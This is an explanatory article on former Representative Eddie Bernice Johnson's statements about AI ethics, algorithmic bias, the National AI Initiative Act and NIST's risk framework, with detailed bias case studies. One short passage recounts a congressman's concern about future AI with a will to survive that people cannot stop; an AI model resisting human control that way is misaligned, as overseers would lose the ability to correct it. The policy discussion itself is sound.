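# Eddie Bernice Johnson's public statements on AI ethics, bias and workforce diversity

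## Who was Eddie Bernice Johnson, and when did she speak about AI?

Eddie Bernice Johnson was a Democrat who represented a Dallas, Texas, district in the US House of Representatives from 1993 until January 2023. In her last four years in office, she chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee), which oversees federal civilian research agencies. She was the lead sponsor of the bill that became the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, standards and education. She also issued public statements about AI from 2018 on. She mainly argued that American leadership in AI depended on developing it responsibly. She warned that biased systems were already discriminating against people, and she wanted everyone to share in the benefits of AI and have access to the training to build it.

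### From nursing to Congress

Johnson came from Waco, where her father was a tailor. She wanted to be a doctor, but a high school counselor told her that a girl could not become one. She went into nursing instead and trained at Saint Mary's College in Indiana because southern schools would not admit her. Her former colleagues told these stories in House floor tributes on January 11, 2024, published in the Congressional Record as *Honoring Congresswoman Eddie Bernice Johnson* (2024). After her training, Johnson returned to Texas, earned a bachelor's degree in nursing and worked for 16 years at the Dallas Veterans Administration Hospital, where she was the first African American chief psychiatric nurse.

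Johnson won a seat in the Texas House of Representatives in 1972. President Jimmy Carter made her a regional director of the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1977, and she returned to elected office in 1986 as a state senator. She entered Congress in 1993 as its first registered nurse. She rose to ranking member of the House Science Committee, the minority party's most senior member, and became chair when Democrats took control of the House in 2019. She was the first woman and the first African American to hold either post. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican throughout her time as chair, recalled that it took him a while to convince her that they had goals in common. After that, he said, she worked with him "hand in glove."

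Johnson retired in January 2023, and Jasmine Crockett, her chosen successor, took over the seat. Johnson died at the end of that year. Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia told the House that she died of an infection after neglect at a Texas rehabilitation facility. He called it malpractice, which was an allegation, not a court finding.

### What the House Science Committee can do

A committee chair has the most influence over the agencies her committee oversees. At a June 2019 hearing, Representative Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, named the three relevant to AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019): the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy.

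NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and voluntary standards. In the 1960s, its staff helped the FBI establish standards for fingerprint technology, as Representative Jay Obernolte recalled in the House Science Committee's *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (2023). NIST can publish a method for testing a system's accuracy, but it cannot fine a company that ignores the method. NSF funds university research and science education. Its influence comes from choosing what to fund and setting the conditions applicants must meet.

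The committee writes laws that authorize research programs and tell these agencies what to work on. These laws permit spending, usually up to a stated sum, but the money comes through separate appropriations bills, which other committees write. The committee also does not control most rules for the private use of AI. Bills on lenders normally go to the Financial Services Committee, and bills on policing to the Judiciary Committee.

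That division of labor has continued after Johnson's tenure. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), the chairs of the Science, Judiciary, and Energy and Commerce committees joined House leaders in signing a March 2026 promise to act on the Trump administration's national AI framework. Lucas, who succeeded Johnson as chair of the Science Committee, brought nine AI bills before it in September 2024 and told members, "They don't impose regulations," in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*. The committee's June 2026 package again relied on voluntary NIST guidelines, this time on preparing data to train AI models, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

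Johnson's proposals fit these powers closely. She asked for research grants, courses, fellowships and voluntary guidance for companies. These requests don't show that she opposed binding rules. She could have sponsored a bill for another committee to consider, but her own committee was where she could advance one.

### The statements

Between June 2018 and September 2022 Johnson put her name to at least ten public texts on AI.

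- June 26, 2018: in *Ranking Member Johnson's Opening Statement for Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2018), a written statement, Johnson asked for research funding, safe development and broad participation.
- June 26, 2019: in *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing* (2019), which she read aloud, Johnson gave examples of discrimination by AI systems and faulted the White House for treating ethics as an add-on.
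- September 24, 2019: in *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for Hearing on AI and the Workforce* (2019), a written statement, Johnson urged caution about rushing AI into use and called for research on jobs and retraining.
- December 9, 2019: in *Chairwoman Johnson's Floor Statement on H.R. 4355* (2019), a statement for a House debate, Johnson supported a bill on deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio.
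- March 2020: in a press release from the House Science Committee Republicans (2020), Johnson and Lucas introduced their AI bill, each with a separate quotation.
- July 22, 2020: in another press release, the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020), Johnson welcomed the House's vote to put the AI initiative into the annual defense bill.
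- December 8, 2020: in a joint statement from the House Science Committee, Johnson and Lucas welcomed the House's vote for the final version of that bill.
- September 2021: in an opinion article, The Hill's *US must not only lead in artificial intelligence*, Johnson explained NIST's work on AI risk to general readers and invited public comments on it.
- June 29, 2022: in *Chairwoman Johnson Opening Statement for Hearing on Privacy* (2022), a written statement, Johnson discussed facial recognition, consent and privacy.
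- September 29, 2022: in *Chairwoman Johnson Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks* (2022), a written statement, Johnson described the sources of harmful bias and reviewed what Congress had asked NSF and NIST to do.

The deepfake bill was introduced by Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and three colleagues, not by Johnson. It directed NSF and NIST to work on detecting manipulated media, according to Nextgov's *Bill to Combat Deepfakes Passes House Committee* (2019), which also reported the sponsors. The article in The Hill came out shortly before the September 15 deadline for comments to NIST, and Hewitt Jones (2021) covered it on September 14 in *US must lead in ethical application of AI*.

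Johnson delivered only one of the five hearing statements aloud, the one from June 2019. The House Science Committee printed her spoken words together with the prepared text, and the two barely differ, mostly where she said "artificial intelligence" instead of "AI." The official records of the other four hearings contain only a written statement from her. These records are the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019), the committee's volume on biometrics, and *Trustworthy AI* (2023). All four statements nevertheless thank the chair and end with Johnson yielding back, as though she had been speaking.

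Congressional staff usually draft texts of this kind, and none of the ten has a named drafter. Some sentences also recur, evidently because someone reused earlier text. In 2018 Johnson wrote that AI's "current and potential applications are numerous," and gave virtual assistants and predictive technologies for customers as examples. The same sentence introduced a list in The Hill three years later, with medical diagnosis in place of virtual assistants.

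The texts are still evidence of what Johnson thought, because a chair would not let her office publish the same positions for four years if she rejected them. But the wording and the technical explanations may not be hers. The emphasis is also hard to interpret, because each hearing had a set subject. Much of the statement for the ethics hearing is about bias, which is absent from the statement for the jobs hearing. This difference probably reflects the subjects of the hearings more than Johnson's priorities.

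There is no way to tell whether Johnson or Lucas contributed a given sentence of their December 2020 joint statement. In the March 2020 release, the two sponsors had stressed different things. Johnson wanted investment "governed by principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness, and transparency." Lucas warned that without a national strategy the country would lose its "narrow global advantage," and he did not mention ethics. The December statement combined both themes under both names. In The Hill, under her name alone, Johnson repeated word for word the sentence claiming that technology can advance without any sacrifice of "safety, security, fairness, or transparency."

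Evidence from outside Johnson's prepared texts supports one of her themes, the inclusion of women and people of color in science and technology. In a memorial tribute in the Congressional Record, Representative Barbara Lee of California told the House about a trip that Johnson led to technology companies in her district when Lee was a new member. Lee said Johnson was adamant that Lee should work on this issue. Memorial tributes flatter their subjects, but this one is specific and describes a conviction that Johnson held long before she wrote about AI.

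### The first statement, June 2018

Johnson wrote her first AI statement while Republicans still controlled the House, for a joint hearing of two subcommittees titled "Artificial Intelligence – With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility." The hearing covered the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence, which would match people across many. The witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, representing the education nonprofit AI4ALL. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who chaired the hearing, said general intelligence was decades away. According to the House Science Committee, she also quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization.

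Johnson spent most of her statement arguing for public funding and did not discuss general intelligence. She wrote that AI depended on basic research in many fields, including the social, behavioral and economic sciences. Other countries were already investing heavily in research and in people, she wrote, and the top spot for world leadership was "open for the taking." She wanted federal funds to draw students into science and engineering and to give experienced workers new skills.

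Her statement mentioned her later themes only briefly. She wrote that the committee should support "safe, responsible development," help close the digital divide, encourage broad participation in AI and prevent algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors or unequal treatment that disadvantage some groups. She gave bias half a sentence and no examples. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, was more explicit at the same hearing when he said that biased data would lead to biased results from "seemingly objective machines." Johnson closed by calling for steady funding of "research, education, and coordination activities," which is close to an outline of the bill she introduced 21 months later.

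### How H.R. 6216 became law

Johnson introduced H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020, with Lucas and four other members as cosponsors. The six were evenly split between Democrats and Republicans. The bill called for a national initiative to coordinate AI research across agencies and included provisions on ethics, standards, bias and education.

The House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists fifteen organizations that endorsed the bill, including IBM, Amazon Web Services, the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University, the Computing Research Association and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. IBM liked the risk framework that NIST was to write and the promise of access to government supercomputers. Workday was pleased that the framework would be voluntary. The Center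 for Data Innovation, a think tank, saw a way to avoid falling behind China, while a transportation group endorsed only the section ordering a study of the workforce. The list includes no civil rights organization or labor union, so it shows that technology companies were comfortable with the bill but little about the people whom Johnson thought biased systems were harming.

The bill became law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and members often attach other measures to because it is so likely to pass. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who also sat on Johnson's committee, offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216 when the House Armed Services Committee took up the defense bill. Because of the addition, the text that the Congressional Record (2020) printed that July gives the number of divisions as four but lists five, the last being the AI act.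 The House passed the defense bill on July 21, 2020, by 295 votes to 125.

The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent, and it was unclear whether the AI provisions would survive the negotiations between the two chambers, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). The provisions stayed in the compromise bill, which the House approved by 335 to 78 on December 8 and the Senate by 84 to 13 on December 11, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2020).

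President Donald Trump then vetoed the whole defense bill. One of his objections concerned Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had told the House that he shared the president's concern but that the issue lay outside the bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020). The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto on December 28, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 to do the same on January 1, 2021, making the National AI Initiative Act law. These were votes on a $740 billion defense bill, so they are weak evidence of how many members shared Johnson's views on AI.

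The Act set up a White House office for the initiative, a committee of agencies and a panel of outside advisers. It also authorized $4.8 billion for NSF, $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy and $400 million for NIST, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

Several people have since claimed credit for the Act. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico called it "my bill" when opening a Joint Economic Committee hearing in June 2024, and there had been a related Senate bill, S. 1558. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chairs the House Science Committee, credited the committee in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*. Johnson wrote in 2022 that she had led the Act alongside Lucas. The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) supports her account, listing her as the sponsor and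 Lucas as the first cosponsor.

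## What did she mean by trustworthy and ethical AI?

Johnson never defined "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI." She spoke mostly of ethics in 2019 and mostly of trustworthy AI in 2021 and 2022, but she doesn't seem to have meant different things by the two terms. Her bill, H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), made leading the world in trustworthy AI a national purpose but didn't include the term among its nine definitions. The enacted law doesn't define it either, so NIST had to. Johnson's own contribution was the view that ethics should be part of building AI from the first day of a research project, and much of what she asked for follows from that view.

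### The argument of June 2019

She explained this view most fully when she opened the ethics hearing on June 26, 2019. She said AI systems had already discriminated against people and nobody fully understood how to prevent it. She also said society was struggling to protect itself from deliberate misuse. Companies and governments had responded with many general principles, and the United States had just endorsed an international set. Johnson considered writing principles easier than turning them into "concrete, effective action," which meant including ethics from the earliest stages of research and education through design and deployment.

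Finally, Johnson argued that as AI crosses borders, somebody's norms will spread with it, and a country that neglected ethics would lose its chance to set them. "Leadership is not just about advancing the technology," she said, "it's about advancing it responsibly."

Jim Baird, the senior Republican at the hearing that day, also linked leadership to values. He said that the United States had to stay ahead in AI or countries with different values would drive the standards. Baird saw a technical lead as a way to protect American values, while Johnson saw attention to values as something that helped earn the lead. Both could be true, but they suggest different priorities when money or time is short. Johnson's claim was the least supported part of her case, because she gave no example of a country that had lost influence over a technology by neglecting its ethics. Jack Clark, then policy director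 of OpenAI, came closest to supporting it. He told the committee that AI systems carry their makers' values to whole populations, and that success would mean offering values "that the rest of the world thinks are the right ones."

The Trump administration had recently issued an executive order on AI leadership and updated a 2016 federal research plan. Johnson called both documents important steps but had two complaints. She said that leadership required money, and that the documents treated ethics, "when mentioning it at all," as "an add-on rather than an integral component" of research. This was a little harsh on the plan. Its priorities included the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI and the safety of AI systems, as Frank Lucas pointed out in a written statement for the same hearing, printed by the House Science Committee. But listing ethics as a separate priority is roughly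 what Johnson meant by an add-on.

She then asked all four witnesses two questions. The first was how AI resembled or differed from other transformative technologies the committee had dealt with, such as quantum science. Clark said AI was advancing and spreading faster. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said a handful of developers could now affect enormous numbers of people. More than 100,000 developers used face analysis tools from Megvii, a company she had audited. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said AI was unusually corporate because few organizations outside large companies had the data and computing power to build it.

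In her second question, Johnson asked whether it is ever too early to bring ethics into AI research and education, and how federal science agencies could encourage it. The wording invited agreement, and Whittaker said it was never too early. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommended the Human Genome Project as a model because it had funded research on its own ethical, legal and social implications. Clark made the most specific proposal for an agency, saying NSF could build ethics into its grantmaking and "gate for ethics on certain grant applications," which would mean screening research proposals before funding them.

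### The ethics statement, from bill to law

Less than nine months later, Johnson's bill included something similar. Clark may not have been the source, because the bill also cites a study that NSF was planning with the National Academies on how to govern research in emerging technologies. Johnson's own reasoning, as stated in the bill, was that harms might be apparent as early as the basic research stage and that thinking about them during the design and review of a project could prevent some of them.

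H.R. 6216 gave NSF 18 months to require an ethics statement with "any proposal for funding." The provision sits among the rules for AI grants, but those words could cover every field. The statement could describe the benefits of the research, its foreseeable risks to society and how to reduce them. Those risks included serious harm, intended or not, from products that someone might later build from the work. NSF's director would have to consider the statement when reviewing the proposal, but would decide how much it counted. This was weaker than Clark's gate because NSF didn't have to turn anyone down.

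Congress left the requirement out of the 2020 law. The United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) contains nearly the same declaration about early harms, but requires only a report to address them. Within six months of the National Academies study, NSF had to report to Congress on options for requiring "an ethics or risk statement" in all or some applications. The Department of Energy had to write a similar report about its own research. Congress kept other parts of Johnson's approach. It ordered fellowships for university faculty in ethics, law and the social sciences to work with AI researchers, and allowed AI education grants to fund the teaching of technology ethics.

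Congress returned to the matter in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a law on semiconductors and federal research. According to the United States Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Act gave NSF 24 months to revise its instructions so that proposals in any field include "ethical and societal considerations," though only "where such considerations are applicable." Applicants may describe readily foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them, or state that they see none. As in the 2020 bill, the director must evaluate these statements but decides whether they affect the award.

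In September 2022, Johnson (2022) wrote approvingly in *Chairwoman Johnson Opening Statement* that the new law directed NSF "to require ethics statements in its award proposals." This fairly summarizes the law's aim but overstates its text, which doesn't use the term "ethics statement" and lets applicants easily avoid the requirement. She also wrote that the 2020 Act "specifically directs" NSF to integrate ethics from the earliest stages. The Act does direct NSF to support ethics teaching and fellowships, but it mentions the earliest stage of research only in a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion.

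An option to report no foreseeable risk makes some sense, because a mathematician or an astronomer may have nothing useful to write. But the provision then depends on how NSF explains what counts as a foreseeable risk. In *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, one legislator described the aim as empowering scientists and engineers to consider the effects of their work, which is a gentler purpose than screening out dangerous projects.

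NSF's deadline was August 9, 2024, but its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* was still accepting advice on how to proceed until December 13, 2024. One of its seven questions was how to put these considerations into proposal instructions and what problems might result. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) replied with a list of common ethical issues from its reviews of AI research. It warned that the list would go out of date as the research changed, so any guidance from NSF would probably need regular revision too.

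NSF has changed its proposal rules in other ways since then. Under a supplement to its guide for applicants, grant recipients are to share the data behind their publications as soon as those publications appear. In June 2026 the agency proposed to replace the whole guide. Its notice listed updates required by statute among the aims, which could include the ethics provision. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes other priorities in the draft, including research security, free access to publications, control of dangerous biological research and review of awards by senior leadership. It covers only selected changes, and an ethics requirement isn't one of them. The comment period closed on August 24 (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*). So two years after the deadline, there was still no sign that NSF had carried out the provision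 Johnson praised.

### The framework for managing AI risks

NIST moved much faster. In her September 2021 article in The Hill, Johnson described NIST's workshops on bias and on explaining how AI systems reach their results. She also asked readers to comment on a planned AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to help organizations find and reduce the risks of AI systems they build or use. She expected it to inform researchers in government and industry. Civil rights groups wanted more from NIST, and had just written to ask for recommendations that would keep federal agencies from adopting discriminatory AI, as Hewitt Jones reported.

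Johnson's original bill shows what she wanted from the framework that the 2020 Act ordered. NIST was to cover properties that matter in every industry, such as fairness, bias and ethics, give practical steps for managing risk, and add case studies from particular sectors. It also had to follow existing voluntary standards as far as possible. The bill barred the framework from requiring any specific solution or product. The framework was therefore voluntary by design, and NIST had no power to enforce it. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, told the September 2022 hearing that companies would adopt the framework if they found it valuable and had helped to write it.

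The Act's one stronger provision required the Department of Energy to review its own policies on AI risk and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with the framework, a duty that private companies do not have.

NIST published the first version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on January 26, 2023, a few weeks after Johnson left Congress. The framework defines trustworthy AI by seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful biases managed. The framework also sorts an organization's work into four functions. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that apply throughout. For a particular system, "map" means working out where people will use it and what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing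 those risks, and "manage" means acting on them.

Tabassi had given the hearing the example of a hospital with an AI tool for cancer screening. The hospital should first ask whether the tool is accurate. It should then ask whether the tool works less well for some groups of patients, whether unfamiliar inputs or an attack could make it fail, and whether someone could extract patients' records from the model. It also has to decide how to explain a result to doctors, technicians and patients, who each need a different explanation. The framework gives the hospital a common vocabulary and a process for these questions, but nobody checks the answers. Clark's suggestion in 2019 went further. He wanted a government agency to test AI systems regularly and tell the public for whom they work badly.

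By the end of her career, Johnson's idea of trustworthy AI was very close to NIST's. In September 2022 she wrote that bias often came from a mix of "human, organizational, and technical factors," so the solution could not be purely technical. Tabassi used almost the same phrase in her testimony that day. Johnson's staff had probably been reading NIST's drafts.

NIST has since added a guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024, and released an outline for a guide on critical infrastructure, in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The original text is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported. The administration also called for federal purchasing rules that favor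 AI systems reflecting "truth rather than social engineering agendas." In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks, alongside new work on evaluating AI models for national security.

It isn't clear how much of Johnson's version this will undo. The instruction does not mention bias or fairness, so NIST could delete a few phrases and leave the seven characteristics alone. It could also treat passages about unequal outcomes for different groups as references to equity, and removing them would take out much of what led Johnson to promote the framework.

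### Should the rules be binding?

Whittaker agreed with Johnson that ethical principles were plentiful and did too little. She drew a different conclusion. In her 2019 testimony she called company principles "a positive start" but said she knew of none with public enforcement behind them. She wanted Congress to regulate, and she made four proposals:

- Government bodies and companies should have to assess the likely effects of an AI system before they acquire or use it.
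- Technology companies should have to waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that block oversight.
- The public should know when AI plays a part in decisions about consumers.
- Whistleblowers and workers who object to a project on grounds of conscience should have stronger protection.

Her reasons had more to do with power than with technical flaws. She said that a few companies controlled the industry and that corporate secrecy made independent testing almost impossible. Those companies built AI to make money, which does not always serve the public good. A system can also do harm even when it works perfectly, for instance when someone uses it to track vulnerable people.

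Research funding and voluntary guidance do little about these problems. A company that wants to hide a bad system can decline to use the framework, and a better test for bias doesn't help an outside researcher who has no access to the system. Buolamwini told the committee that government-funded research on AI and people should have to document which demographic groups its data included and left out. Johnson's bill included this idea in nearly the same words, but as part of guidance for organizations that chose to share data. Buolamwini also proposed a 0.5 percent tax on the revenue of six large technology companies to pay for independent research, and the bill had no equivalent.

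Johnson's approach had support from business. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the September 2022 hearing that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" of AI. According to the House Science Committee, he argued that the technology was still developing and that voluntary standards could adapt to it. He said companies were more likely to accept the result of NIST's process because NIST had consulted widely, and he wanted that process to finish before Congress decided anything. He also warned that the country was in a race with China and Russia. The Chamber did want one binding rule, a national standard on consumer privacy. Crenshaw added that voluntary guidance can be enforced to some extent, because agencies can act against a company that falsely claims to follow it.

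The Chamber's preference is unsurprising, since its members would have to pay for compliance, but its point about timing has some merit. Tabassi told the same hearing that the meaning of fairness changes with the setting. A law that set one measure for hiring, lending and medicine would probably get some of them wrong. This is a reason not to write detailed technical rules too early, but a much weaker reason to reject Whittaker's proposals, because a company can disclose that it uses AI, or let outsiders test it, before anyone has agreed on how to measure fairness.

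Others at the 2022 hearing doubted that voluntary rules could be enough. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether it was naive to think such rules could last indefinitely. When Tabassi replied that NIST was not a regulator, he said the question would ultimately come back to Congress. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, said companies would adopt security and privacy protections when the market or public policy made them a condition of selling their products. Navrina Singh, whose company sells tools for overseeing AI, favored standards that could make disclosure mandatory. She said her customers were willing to publish reports on their systems but held back because they didn't know how they would compare with competitors.

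Johnson did not take a side in her statement for that hearing. She called the work under the 2020 Act key to dealing with the problems of fast-moving AI and asked what more the country could do. Her view of the problems was closer to Whittaker's than to the Chamber's, but she never proposed a binding rule for private companies, so in practice her program was closer to the Chamber's position.

### Which risks did she have in mind?

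Johnson discussed bias more than any other risk. In 2019 she also raised deliberate misuse and the risk that a badly trained system would perform worse than a human expert, for example in diagnosing disease. She discussed job losses in a statement that September and deepfakes in another that December. In The Hill she wrote that more autonomous devices and more data would worsen existing privacy and cybersecurity problems, and she raised privacy again in June 2022. AI was already causing these harms or soon could.

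She did not write about losing control of advanced AI, where systems more capable than people pursue their own goals and people can't stop them. She came closest at the 2019 hearing, when she mentioned the "hostile terminators" of the movies, but only to introduce the AI designed for specific tasks that was already in use.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on her committee, thought this was a serious omission from the debate. At the September 2022 hearing he entered into the record an article he had written 22 years earlier, "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species." He asked whether anyone was working on how to get the benefits of AI without creating a machine with general intelligence, self-awareness and a will to survive. Tabassi said she knew of no such research. Isbell said people discussed these questions all the time, but he knew of no large research program, partly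 because nobody had any idea how to build general intelligence. Sherman expected the problem to arise in the second half of the century and complained that everyone was concentrating on the next decade.

Johnson had submitted her written statement before this exchange, so her silence on general intelligence wasn't a reply to Sherman. Such silence was also normal in Congress at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and Johnson left office soon afterward. The subject was not entirely new to her, though, since it had been on the agenda of the committee's 2018 hearing.

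The law she sponsored goes slightly further than her statements. It requires the initiative's outside advisers to report on "progress toward artificial general intelligence." It also directs the Department of Energy to fund research on the safety and control of AI systems, topics that Johnson's original bill had also listed for NSF grants. "Control" here probably refers to ordinary engineering, such as keeping a machine within its limits, but the wording is broad enough to allow funding for work on Sherman's question too.

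## What did she say about algorithmic bias, and was she right?

Johnson gave six examples of biased AI systems, three in 2019 and three in 2021, and cited no study for any of them. She was right about the general problem. Excellent evidence supports her example about health risk, but her claim about predictive policing went further than the research of the time. She explained the causes of bias better in 2022 than she had in 2019.

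### Her six examples

At the June 2019 ethics hearing, Johnson said AI systems "have been shown to exhibit" discrimination by gender in job ads, by race in predictive policing, and by socioeconomic status in the choice of zip codes for products or services. In her 2021 article in The Hill, she named systems that predict credit scores, health care risks and "recruitment potential." The studies and news reports below fit her examples in subject and date, but it is only an inference that she or her staff relied on them.

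The job ads probably come from *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta. They created simulated web users who differed only in the gender listed in their Google ad settings, sent them to job sites and recorded which ads they saw afterward. An ad for a service promising executive jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for male users and 318 times for female users. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or competing advertisers had caused the gap.

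The mention of recruitment very likely refers to an experimental hiring tool at Amazon, which Reuters exposed in 2018. Buolamwini described it to Johnson's committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of hiring data, and it ranked résumés lower if they included the word "women's" or the names of certain women's colleges.

The zip code example resembles what a 2016 Bloomberg investigation found about Amazon's same-day delivery. In Atlanta, Chicago, Washington and Johnson's own city of Dallas, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. Amazon said it considered where its subscribers and warehouses were, not race. The match is imperfect, because Johnson spoke of socioeconomic discrimination and it isn't clear that Amazon's method counted as AI. The credit example is even harder to match,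 but one possibility is *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), in which Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit files contained less information.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019) cites "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions," a law review article published two months before the hearing. The article argues that departments with a history of civil rights violations produce distorted records, which the software then uses as if they were accurate. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They found that police using it would have targeted Black residents at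 about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

But this was a simulation. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported on a field trial in Los Angeles that randomly alternated between patrol areas chosen by an algorithm and areas chosen by human analysts. The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the three researchers had helped found a company that sold such software, and the trial could not detect any bias that the analysts and the algorithm shared. Still, Johnson's claim would have been better supported if she had said that predictive policing could repeat racial discrimination, rather than that researchers had already shown it doing so.

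### The health-risk case

Her mention of health risk almost certainly rests on a study published in October 2019, four months after the ethics hearing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial system that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the people with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

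Obermeyer and his colleagues had the system's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which is unusual for outside researchers. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3 percent. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

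The scores did not measure need fairly, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at the same scores.

The system used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Sicker patients generally cost more, but only if they get treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggested other causes, such as trouble with transportation or time off work, distrust of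 the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A system that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

The researchers measured the effect of a correction in two ways and got quite different numbers. First, they simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Second, they trained new systems on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the system was trained to predict cost, and 26.7 percent when it was trained to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions. The first result is a better measure of how unfair the selection was, and the second is a better guide to what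 a hospital could gain by changing what its system predicts.

The system that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the group chosen by the system that predicted cost. A hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have a reason to keep predicting cost.

### What did she think caused bias?

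In 2019, Johnson said that the people behind algorithms "can unwittingly introduce their personal biases" and that developers then train the systems on data that is biased "in ways both known and unknown." The second explanation fits Amazon's hiring tool well, but neither fits the health case very well. The designers in that case chose the wrong thing to predict, but nothing in the study suggests that they were prejudiced, and the cost records were accurate.

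Jack Clark of OpenAI had named this third cause at the same hearing, saying that problems typically arose when people failed to give systems "the right objectives" or the right training data, according to the House Science Committee. The Register (2019), reporting on the hearing, also observed that the issues Johnson described weren't necessarily technical. The health system did its assigned job properly, so a search for programming errors would have found nothing.

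Johnson's later explanations gave more weight to society and institutions. In The Hill, she wrote that algorithmic bias often reflected "systemic racial and gender-based biases." In September 2022, she went further, arguing that bias came from a mix of human, organizational and technical factors. She still listed designers' implicit biases and unrepresentative data, but only as two of many possible causes. She wanted AI to be written, tested and deployed in an inclusive and accountable way.

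Six months earlier, NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had made much the same argument. In statistics, bias is a systematic departure from the truth, and NIST considered this definition too narrow to convey all the risks. Announcing the publication, NIST described three sources of bias:

- Systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups.
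- Human bias affects how people interpret data and fill in what is missing, as when officials suspect someone of a crime because of the neighborhood they live in.
- Computational and statistical bias comes from the data and the programming, for instance when a training set includes too few women.

NIST called for a "socio-technical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The health case shows why this is useful. Unequal access to care lowered spending on Black patients, the developers used spending as a measure of need, and the software learned the resulting pattern. Better code could not have fixed the unequal access, but the developers could have kept much of its effect out of the scores by choosing something better to predict.

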